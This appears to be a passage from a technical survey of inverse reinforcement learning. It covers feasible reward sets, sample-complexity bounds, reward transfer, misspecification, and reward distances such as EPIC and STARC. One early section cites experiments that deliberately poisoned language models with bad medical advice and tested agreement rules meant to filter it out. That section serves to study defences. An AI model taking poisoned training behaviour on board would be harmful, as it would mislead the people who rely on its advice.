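The second term, weighted by λ, compares each action with doing nothing, averaged over the plausible rewards. Because the penalty applies to single actions rather than whole plans, the robot can start a plan and pause before an irreversible step. In a simulated kitchen, one source rewarded cake and the other toast, and both dishes required dough. The robot was meant to make the dough and then stop. MIRD and a broader variant were the least likely to let one reward overwhelm the other, although they sometimes did nothing instead of making dough.

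How broad the distribution should be depends on how the sources might be wrong. In another test, both sources also gave a small reward for pasta, which uses flour but not dough. If one source was wrong about cake and the other about toast, pasta was the best dish, and the robot should have kept the flour. The broader variant allows for this by mixing the two sources' weights feature by feature, so it kept the flour. MIRD covered only behaviour between making cake and making toast, so it made dough. A wider set of candidates offers more protection but supports fewer useful actions. If the set contains every reward and its negative, no action scores higher than the default under all of them.

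### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The guarantee for consensus sampling counts abstaining as safe, but abstaining does harm when someone needs the output. In the example with Z = 0.5 and an average risk of 0.0001, allowing ten rounds instead of one cuts abstentions from 50% to 0.1% and raises the risk by at most 0.0001. Stopping after one round is worthwhile only if an unsafe output does at least about 5,000 times as much harm as an abstention. A program with a hidden backdoor may do that much harm, but a bad restaurant recommendation is very unlikely to.

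Many tasks also lack a safe default. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a surgical robot cannot safely pause halfway through an operation. In an MDP, doing nothing is another action whose value depends on the true reward.

In the corridor, the agreement rule can do badly even though little is at stake. The candidates disagree at x, but going the wrong way loses only 0.495, and waiting one step for an answer that could prevent this mistake loses just as much. If nobody answers and the agent waits forever, it loses 49.5, a hundred times as much as going the wrong way. Disagreement about the best action is therefore a poor reason to stop by itself. The agent should also consider how much it would lose under each candidate by taking the action that is best under the other, which is what the value of an answer measures. But that calculation needs probabilities and a common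 scale for the candidates, so the cautious approach still has the problems of averaging.

### When all the candidates are wrong together

Agreement also gives no protection against an error that every candidate shares. Narang and colleagues trained four models on the same useful task, and trained some of them on bad medical advice as well. Their rule accepted whatever at least three models supported. With one, two and three badly trained models, it produced 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 answers to medical questions. Requiring all four to agree would block more of the harm, but can also remove useful behaviour that only one model lacks. In a test where three of the four models had learned to make jokes, requiring unanimity removed the habit completely.

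A simple formula shows how much correlation matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two models accept a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 3.7% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied the formula behind these figures to 15 language models. They found that up to 37% of the claims both models in a pair accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but had little effect on shared mistakes. Under one method of reading the models' internal activations, pairs from the same family shared 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families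 shared 8.9%. Under another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the difference between the models.

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors. How often models share errors also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer, which no rule based only on agreement can detect. This happened on 0.4% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, 3% in a graduate science benchmark and 14% in a broad test with ten options per question.

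Candidate rewards learned from the same demonstrations can also share errors, for example about the cupboard that the expert never enters. If they all overrate the cupboard, an agreement rule lets the robot go there without asking. Sampling more candidates from the same posterior would not help, but asking about the cupboard would.

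## Can demonstrations bring the learned reward close to the true one?

The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) requires a learned reward within ε of the true one at every state-action pair. With enough demonstrations, a learner can estimate the whole feasible set to any desired precision, but demonstrations alone don't identify the true reward within it. Narrowing the set requires either a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations from the same expert in a second environment, or a stronger assumption about how the expert chooses actions.

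### How errors in the data become errors in the reward

In the recipe for an optimal expert's feasible rewards, r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s,a), the expectation depends on the transition probabilities p, and the penalty A applies only to actions the expert never takes. In practice the learner has only estimates of p and of the expert's policy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, worked out how errors in these estimates affect the reward. Their proof puts the estimates into the formula and keeps V and A the same. The term V(s) then cancels, and the gap between the true feasible reward r and its estimated partner r̂ is at most

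A(s,a) × 1{the learner wrongly thinks the expert takes a in s} + γ |Σ₍s′₎ (p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)|,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

Both kinds of error can occur with the cleaning robot, whose states are worth 9 (hall) and 10 (kitchen). If the learner wrongly records that the expert sometimes stays in the hall, it drops the penalty of 9 − 8.3 = 0.7 and gives staying a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.2. If it instead estimates that moving to the kitchen fails 5% of the time, it gives moving a reward of 9 − 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9) = 0.045 instead of 0.

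The policy error disappears once the learner knows which actions the expert takes. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one observation per state is enough. The transition error is harder to remove, and its effect on the reward grows with the horizon because it is multiplied by V. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V can be as large as 100, so a total error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities allows a reward error of up to 0.99.

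This error does no harm if the learner has identified the expert's actions correctly and plans with the same wrong transition model. By construction, the estimated reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the estimated environment, so the two mistakes cancel. The error does harm when the learner later corrects its transition model without recomputing the reward, or uses the reward in another environment.

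### A close set does not give a close reward

Since many rewards fit the same behaviour, theorists measure accuracy by comparing whole sets. The Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set and the estimated one is

max{ sup_r inf_r̂ d(r, r̂), sup_r̂ inf_r d(r, r̂) },

where r ranges over the true set, r̂ over the estimated set, and d is the distance between two rewards. In words, take each reward in either set, find its nearest partner in the other set, and report the largest of these distances. Lindner and colleagues use a related pair of conditions and compare them to recall and precision. The first ensures that the estimated set misses no true candidate, and the second that it contains no reward far from all the true ones.

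Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that small errors in the estimates lead to a small Hausdorff distance. Their result covers undiscounted tasks that last H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. Each state-action pair at each step gets a score, which is the total error in the next-state probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert takes that action, all multiplied by the number of steps left. If ρ is the largest score, the Hausdorff distance in the sup-norm is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ). With ten steps, a transition error of 0.01 and no mistakes about the expert's actions, ρ is 0.1 and the distance is at most about 0.18.

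The theorem guarantees that for every true feasible reward, some estimated reward is close to it. To apply the bound on the loss, the learner needs to know that the estimated reward it selected is close to the expert's own reward. This is a stronger claim, and it does not follow from the theorem, however much data the learner has.

The zero reward belongs to both the true set and the estimated set, so its distance to the nearest reward in the other set is zero. A learner with unlimited data could bring the Hausdorff distance between the sets to zero and still select the zero reward. For the cleaning robot, this reward is at distance 1 from the true one and makes every policy optimal. The robot could move back and forth between the rooms forever and lose 9, which is all of the available value.

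Ruling out ties solves only part of the problem. If the expert's policy is the only optimal one under the reward the learner selects, planning with that reward in the expert's environment loses nothing. But the expert's policy is also the only optimal one under the shaped reward that gives 4.5 for moving to the kitchen, and that reward makes the robot push at the locked door forever.

Zhao and colleagues use a stricter comparison, pairing each true reward with the estimated reward built from the same V and A rather than with the nearest one. Their distance is never smaller than the corresponding Hausdorff distance. The learner still doesn't know which V and A produce the expert's reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli say it is an open question how a guarantee for the set relates to a guarantee for one selected reward.

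An experiment by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues suggests that the choice of reward from the feasible set matters in practice. On randomly generated MDPs, they estimated this set and selected a reward from it in four ways. Three standard selection rules, including one that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, soon gave good policies. Random selection improved with more data, but its error did not easily get close to zero.

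Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli found that three common restrictions, which might be used to exclude useless rewards from the start, make the feasible set unstable. One is that rewards depend only on the state. Suppose the expert picks an action because it leads to the better of two possible next states slightly more often than the alternative does. A tiny estimation error can reverse which action seems more likely to reach the better state, and every estimated reward must then rate that state no higher than the other. If the true rewards of the two states are 1 and −1, the nearest estimated reward gives 0 to both, so it is at distance 1 from the true reward however small the estimation error was. When rewards may also depend on actions, a small bonus for the expert's action compensates for the error.

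Requiring the reward to stay the same at every step causes a similar jump, of at least 1/4. Requiring the expert's actions to be better than all others by a fixed margin would exclude the zero reward, but it can leave the estimated set empty.

### How much data the feasible set requires

The table compares the main results for n states, k actions, permitted error ε and permitted probability of failure δ, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first and third rows count samples from a simulator that the learner can query about any state-action pair, and the last two count whole episodes of H steps.

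| Source and setting | Sufficient | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, simulator, discounted | nk/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | – |
| Lindner and colleagues, exploration | H⁵nk/ε² | – |
| Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, simulator | H³nk(n + ln(1/δ))/ε² | H³nk(n + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, exploration | H⁴n²k/ε² | H³nk min(n,k)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues, stored data | H⁴n²C/ε² | H²nC min(n,k)/ε² |

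The rows are not directly comparable because each work measures error differently. In the first row, ε is an error in optimal action values, and Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues multiply it by 2/(1−γ) to get a limit on a policy's loss. The reward theorem gives a tighter limit for their simplest algorithm, which stops only when it has determined every reward to within (1−γ)ε. A policy that is optimal for the right estimated reward therefore loses at most 2ε.

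The first two rows grow linearly with the number of states, and the third grows quadratically. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues guarantee accuracy for one chosen pair of rewards, so the learner only has to estimate the average of one function V over the next states. A Hausdorff guarantee covers every feasible reward at once, including the one whose V magnifies the estimation errors most, so the learner must estimate the entire distribution over next states for each state-action pair.

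In the third row, the upper and lower bounds have the same form but very different constants. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 8.7 million samples and the upper bound is about 3.9 trillion. Both bounds assume the learner knows the expert's policy.

Real problems may be easier than the worst case. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues also developed a method that samples a state-action pair more often if its reward matters for choosing a policy in the new environment. On a chain of six states, it reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed. But all these methods rely on a table of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) reports that no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

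### What stored data can and cannot show

A learner with a fixed set of recordings cannot visit the state-action pairs it knows least about. In the last row of the table, the coverage coefficient C measures this limitation. For each state-action pair at each step, Zhao and colleagues divide the probability that the policy of interest visits the pair by the probability that the data-collecting policy does. They add up these ratios, divide the total by nH, and require the result to be at most C. If the policy of interest visits any pair that the data-collecting policy never visits, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

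When the recordings come from a deterministic expert and we want to evaluate the expert's own policy, C is 1, and about H³n²/ε² episodes are enough. With high probability, each estimated reward then gives nearly the right value to the expert's policy and is nowhere higher than its true partner. Zhao and colleagues keep the estimates from being too high by subtracting a penalty wherever the recordings contain little data, such as in the cupboard that the expert never enters. A policy that is optimal for the estimated reward is therefore nearly optimal for its true partner, but that partner may not be the expert's own reward.

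It is also hard to tell from stored data whether the expert takes an action rarely or never. This matters because the penalty A applies only to actions the expert never takes. Zhao and colleagues assume that the expert takes each of its actions with at least some minimum probability, and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse of that minimum. This assumption is unnecessary if someone labels each recorded action as one the expert would or would not take.

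Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in a certain sense, inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. This holds for estimating the set of feasible rewards, but that set alone cannot guarantee a policy that is good for the true reward, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning produces.

### Evidence that shrinks the set

More demonstrations of the same behaviour in the same environment make the estimate of the feasible set more accurate, but they don't shrink the true set. Other kinds of evidence do. Even demonstrations from someone who performs worse than the expert can shrink it, if the learner knows how much worse. In the one-state problem with two actions, an expert who always picks a shows that r(a) is at least r(b). Suppose a second person with the same reward always picks b and loses at most 0.1 per step. The gap r(a) − r(b) must then lie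 between 0 and 0.1, which reduces the half-plane of feasible rewards to a narrow strip.

A limited planning horizon can help too, because an expert behaves differently as the end approaches. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 controls the cleaning robot for a fixed number of steps under an unchanging reward. If the robot is in the hall at the last step, only the immediate rewards of 0.2 and 0 matter, so the expert moves about 45% of the time. One step earlier, where the robot ends up also matters, and the expert moves about 57% of the time. The log-odds of moving are 0.464 higher at the earlier step. This increase equals γ times the difference between the last-step values of the kitchen and the hall, so dividing by γ = 0.9 gives 0.515 for that difference.

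The learner cannot infer that difference from a single unchanging policy. A learner that knows the difference can work out all four rewards up to a constant, but it must also know when the task ends. The calculation fails if the reward may change from step to step, as the bounds of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli allow.

Demonstrations from a second environment help in a similar way. An entropy-regularised expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping terms of the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. These terms depend on the transitions, so a second environment has a different space of them. A reward that fits the experts in both environments can differ from the true one only by terms in both spaces. Both spaces always contain the constants. If they share nothing else, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues found, and the reward then transfers to any environment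 with the same states and actions.

### How different the environments must be

This test gives a yes-or-no answer, and it assumes the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that the test can be badly misleading when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

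In one example, an expert earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The two environments pass the test for any β above zero. But the expert has almost no control in either, so it acts almost at random, and the reversed reward, which penalises state 1, explains its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward.

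A third environment lets the agent choose whether to stay in state 1. With γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, an agent with the true reward stays there about 66% of the time when it has the choice. An agent with the reversed reward stays about 36% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angle between the two spaces of shaping terms. Demonstrations from each environment confine the reward to a band around the true reward, running in the direction of that environment's shaping terms. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, while two nearly parallel bands overlap in a long one, and the learned reward may be anywhere in it. If θ is the relevant angle and both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any other environment is at most

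ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ depend on the form of the entropy bonus and on the problem.

Part of this result comes from entropy regularisation. In the reward theorem, the loss can grow in proportion to the reward error. For an agent that also collects an entropy bonus, the loss grows at most with the square of the error, because a small error changes the agent's action probabilities only slightly. Suppose two actions are equally good, λ is 1, and the learner overestimates one action's reward by 0.05 and underestimates the other's by 0.05. The agent then picks the overestimated action about 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125 per step, counting the entropy bonus, whereas the linear bound would allow 0.1.

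However, the formula's constants are very large. For two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, an entropy weight of 1 and rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the formula multiplies ε̂ by about 13 quadrillion, even if the environments are as different as possible. With Tsallis entropy, another form of entropy, the factor is about 18 billion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case limits and that tighter ones may be possible. They also ran experiments on a windy grid, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from experts who faced winds from different directions. Rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger, which made the two environments more different.

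A reward learned from one expert can also transfer to similar environments. The bound for this case has a part that shrinks with better data and a part that depends only on how much the environments differ.

An expert who always acts optimally gives less information, because watching such an expert in one environment shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues therefore consider it unavoidable to assume that every reward feasible in the first environment is also feasible in the second, although this assumption fails in the locked door example.

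### Choosing where to watch the expert

Environments can differ in what they reveal about the reward, so it matters which ones the learner uses. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing environments from a fixed list. The learner first watches the expert in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where it would learn the most about the parts of the reward it knows least. Villin and colleagues proved that the largest loss across the list then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the length of the list, although the first phase may take longer with more environments.

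For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that matter there but that no environment on the list reveals. More demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reduce this term.

The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments after the learner had received 100 demonstrations. The problems had 20 states and 5 actions. In one set of ten training environments, every pair differed by a similar amount, while in the other set some pairs were much more alike than others.

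| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Informative environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn, then informative ones | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Watching the expert in several environments made the largest difference when the training set was evenly varied. In both sets, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy, although the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better. An earlier test by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues found the opposite. The expert crossed a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle, and the learned reward and copied policy were then tested with a different chance of getting past the obstacle.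 The learned reward still led to an optimal policy, while the copied policy did worse the more the new grid differed from the old. The rewards in the earlier test depended only on the state, whereas Villin and colleagues allowed a separate reward for each state-action pair, which allows more rewards that fit in one environment and fail in another.

In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, choosing informative mazes from the start reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes that the expert could not solve. An entropy-regularised expert that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the places it can reach are equally rewarding. The theory covers only the version with the preliminary phase, although skipping that phase worked better in both experiments.

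### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert's choices depend on the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong this assumption can be before the inferred reward is far from the true one. They call one model of the expert ε-robust to another if a learner that assumes the first always infers a reward within ε of the true one when the expert follows the second. Their distance between rewards ignores harmless changes such as shaping.

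The entropy-regularised model infers differences in reward from the logarithm of the odds between actions, so even a mild mistake in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Suppose a person's reward for pressing the right button is 9.2 higher than for pressing the wrong one. With λ = 1, the model predicts one wrong press in 10,000. If the person's finger sometimes slips, raising the rate to 1 in 100, their behaviour changes by less than one percentage point, but the learner infers a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, which is half the true one. If someone then offered a bonus of 6 for pressing the wrong button, an agent maximising the inferred reward would press it, but the person would refuse.

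Mistakes about discounting can do unlimited damage. Skalse and Abate proved that if a model of the expert cannot detect potential shaping, the learned reward may fail under a different discount factor, however close the two factors are. The only exception is an environment in which the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The cause is that shaping is harmless only for the discount factor used to compute it. With an old factor of γ₁ and a new one of γ₂, the shaping term splits into

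γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The bracket is harmless under the new factor, but the last term acts as a real reward for entering or staying in s′.

Suppose the learner infers the cleaning robot's reward with γ = 0.9 and happens to select a version shaped by a potential of 100 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. The shaping adds 90 for moving to the kitchen, −10 for staying there and −100 for leaving. If the robot now plans with γ = 0.91, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 90 − 0.91 × 9/0.09 = −1, while staying in the hall is worth 0.2/0.09, or about 2.2. The robot stays in the hall and loses most of the achievable value because the discount factor changed by 0.01. Limiting the size of the rewards would also limit the loss, since the last term grows with Φ.

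More data does not correct errors of this kind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow each of K experts to depart from the optimal policy for the true reward, as long as the two policies' values differ by at most ε_mis under every reward the learner considers. Policies optimal for the true reward may then fall short of optimal under the learned reward by up to an additional 2Kε_mis, however many demonstrations the learner collects. With two experts and an ε_mis of 0.01, this adds 0.04 to ε̂. Multiplying this by the transfer constants above makes the guarantee vacuous.

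The learner also cannot simply infer the model of the expert along with the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot recover both from a single set of data by preferring the simplest combined explanation.

### Experts who are still learning

People often act before they know what they like. A new user of a film service may try several genres before finding out that they prefer thrillers, and a system that treats every choice as expert behaviour will misread the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning their preferences, without seeing the rewards they receive.

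The first assumption is only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the person's average loss per step tends to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying the person's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is one state, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. With several states, the observer copies the person's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

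But the observer cannot learn the size of the rewards. A person who always picks the first action may value the other actions just as highly or not at all, as with an optimal expert. So no method can guarantee a small ε, even if it always identifies the best action.

A guarantee is possible under the stronger assumption that the person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × their current estimate of its reward), and that these estimates approach the true rewards over time. A larger β makes the person's choices more reliable here, whereas it did the opposite in the earlier formula for a Boltzmann expert. The observer estimates the rewards from the logarithm of how frequently the person has picked each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total reward across actions, the largest error in the observer's estimates shrinks towards zero if the person learns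 fast enough and takes every action often enough.

The bound on the observer's error shrinks more slowly when the person rarely picks the worse action. Suppose the rewards of two actions differ by 1.1, and the person's total estimation error grows with the square root of the number of choices. If β is 1, a fully informed person picks the worse action 25% of the time, and the bound after 10,000 choices is about 0.46, with 95% confidence. If β is about 4.2, a fully informed person picks the worse action only 1% of the time, and the bound rises to about 3.5, more than three times the difference the observer is trying to measure.

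## Is the largest error the right measure of closeness?

The theorem that limits the loss to 2ε/(1−γ) measures closeness by ε, the largest reward error at any state-action pair. ε can be computed from the two reward tables without knowing the transitions or the starting state, and the limit holds in every environment with the same states and actions. If the dynamics are unknown, no smaller number could bound the change in value for every policy. In an environment where the agent can stay forever at the pair with the largest error, the value of doing so differs by exactly ε/(1−γ) between the two rewards.

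### Far apart but equivalent, close but opposite

Multiplying the cleaning robot's reward by 100 gives a reward at sup-norm distance 99 from the original. The theorem's bound on the loss is then 1,980, even though the robot behaves exactly as before. Shaping can also change the reward without changing the robot's behavior, as in the earlier example, where the shaped reward was at distance 5 from the original.

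The largest error can also be small when the learned policy fails completely. Let r be the robot's usual reward, and suppose the true reward is 0.01r and the learned one is −0.01r. They differ by at most 0.02, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.4. Under the learned reward, every action except moving has a negative reward, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever and collects nothing. The best policy collects 0.09, so the loss is small in absolute terms but equals all the reward the robot could have collected.

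This second problem matters only if the unit of reward is arbitrary. If a reward of 1 means one euro, a loss of 9 cents is negligible. In inverse reinforcement learning the unit usually is arbitrary, and then it is more informative to compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue for this comparison and raise both objections to ordinary distances between rewards.

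### Weighting errors by visits

The theorem also counts errors that no relevant policy ever encounters. Its proof splits the loss into three brackets, the first of which is the error in the value of the best policy π\* and the last the error in the value of the learned policy π̂. Each is an average of reward errors over that policy's visits, divided by 1−γ. The theorem replaces both averages with ε. Keeping them gives a tighter limit:

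V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) [Σ₍s,a₎ d\*(s,a) |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| + Σ₍s,a₎ d̂(s,a) |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)|],

where d\* and d̂ are the occupancy measures of the two policies. Suppose the robot's learned reward is right except that it gives −50 instead of 0 for leaving the kitchen. Then ε is 50 and the plain limit is 1,000. The new limit is zero, because neither policy ever leaves the kitchen.

The derivation assumes that π̂ is optimal under the learned reward but assumes nothing about π\*. The same inequality therefore bounds how far π̂ falls short of any other policy, including the policy of an imperfect expert.

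A learner can estimate the learned reward's average error over the expert's visits by asking people to rate a sample of the recorded steps. It cannot estimate the average over the learned policy's visits this way, because the demonstrations don't show where that policy will go. Suppose the expert spends 0.1% of its discounted time in the cupboard, and the learned reward is right everywhere except for staying there, where it gives 1.1 instead of 0. The average error over the expert's visits is only 0.0011, and a test on 1,000 recorded steps would include the cupboard about once. But a robot that plans with this reward spends 90% of its time in the cupboard, so the average error over its own visits is 0.99. The expert's visits add 0.011 to the limit on the loss and the robot's visits add 9.9, while the robot's actual loss is 9, as before.

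Rating the learned policy's own behaviour would expose this error. But after the correction, the planner may choose another overestimated pair, so someone has to repeat the check. The alternative is to limit how far the learned policy's behaviour shifts from the expert's. If the learned policy visits no pair more than K times as often as the expert does, its average error is at most K times the expert's. In the cupboard example K is 900, so an average error of 0.0011 for the expert allows one of up to 0.99 for the learned policy.

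### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Two families of distances remove the effects of scaling and shaping before comparing rewards. Both canonicalise each reward, replacing it with a standard representative of all its shaped versions, then normalise its size and measure the distance between the results. They are pseudometrics, so two different rewards can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this property as ideal for recognising rewards that have different numerical values but lead to the same policies.

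Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first, called EPIC. It works with rewards R(s,a,s′) that may depend on the next state. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, such as uniform ones. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 raises R(s,a,s′) by γ and lowers the expected value of γR(s′,A,S′) by γ, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the potential of s and any constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and reports √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

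STARC, the family that Skalse and colleagues proposed, takes account of the environment's transitions. One of its canonical forms uses a fixed policy π with values V^π and replaces each reward with

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s).

This is the gain from taking action a once before following π, compared with following π from the start. For the robot, let π be the policy of always staying put, which is worth 2 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. Staying then has a canonical reward of 0 in both rooms. The canonical reward for moving is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 in the hall and 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2 in the kitchen. Under the shaped reward, π is worth 2 in the hall and 5 in the kitchen, and the canonical reward for moving from the hall is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 − 2, which is again 7. The other canonical rewards are also the same under both rewards.

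The table compares several rewards with the robot's true reward. EPIC uses uniform distributions, and STARC divides each canonical reward by its Euclidean length, so STARC distances run from 0 to 2. The last column assumes the kitchen door is locked.

| Reward compared with the true one | Sup-norm | EPIC | STARC, door open | STARC, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 0.9, hall 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
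| True reward times 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, recomputed from the room reached | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, stored as a table | 5 | 0.65 | 0 | 2 |
| True reward reversed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reversed reward is closer to the true one in sup-norm than either shaped version is. The stored table shows how EPIC and STARC differ. With the door open, the table ranks all policies correctly, and its STARC distance is 0. With the door locked, it makes the robot push at the door forever, and the distance is the largest possible. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it gives 0.65 in both cases, which is too high when the door is open and too low when it is locked. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the transitions of the environment where the agent will act.

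EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that never happen, such as staying in the hall and arriving in the kitchen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on transitions outside its training data. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, which uses the environment's transitions in the canonical form. Skalse and colleagues reply that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and that no limit on the loss has been proven for it.

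### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small d guarantees a small relative loss. More exactly, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ U × (max V − min V) × d,

where V is the value under the true reward and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. Completeness is the converse. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, switching between some such pair of policies loses at least L × (max V − min V) × d. Completeness also requires two rewards to be at distance zero if neither distinguishes between any policies. The sup-norm has neither property. Every STARC distance has both, and Skalse and colleagues proved that any other distance with both properties differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

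For one STARC distance, soundness has a short proof. Measure the size of a reward by the gap between its best and worst policies' values. Scale both canonical rewards so that this gap is 1, and let d be the gap for their difference. If V₁ and V₂ are the values under the scaled true and learned rewards, then

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) = [(V₁−V₂)(π₁) − (V₁−V₂)(π₂)] + [V₂(π₁) − V₂(π₂)].

The first bracket is at most d by definition, and the second is at most zero because π₁ does not have the higher value under the learned reward. Canonicalising shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the relative loss under the original true reward is also at most d. For the robot's estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, d is 0.15, so the loss is at most 15% of 9, or about 1.3, compared with the plain theorem's bound of 2. Unlike the plain theorem, this result also covers an agent that only partly optimises the learned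 reward, as long as its new policy has at least as high a value under that reward as its old one.

EPIC does have a proven limit on the loss. Gleave and colleagues showed that an optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most

16 K ‖r‖ D/(1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy can make a transition more likely, at any step, than it is in the distribution that EPIC averages over. With n states, k actions and a uniform distribution, K is at most n²k whatever the dynamics, so the guarantee extends to environments that nobody has tested. But it is weak. For the same estimates K is 8 and the formula gives about 45, although the robot cannot lose more than 9.

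Skalse and colleagues nevertheless proved that EPIC is unsound, because ‖r‖ can be very large when the gap between the best and worst policies is very small. In the robot example, we can add 100 to both the true reward and its reverse for the impossible transition of staying in the hall and arriving in the kitchen. This large shared term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance falls from 1 to about 0.014, even though the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. The limit proved by Gleave and colleagues still holds, but it now allows a loss of more than 600.

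EPIC is also incomplete, as the stored table shows. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit on the loss in every environment, because in some environments the choice of actions makes no difference. STARC avoids this objection because it depends on the environment.

The difference also appears in experiments. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each distance correlated with the loss. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. It also depended on the choice of norm. Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one unsuitable pair of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. Estimating the distance by sampling is harder. In a simulated robot arm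 with continuous states, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance to a completely reversed reward was still much larger, at 1.71.

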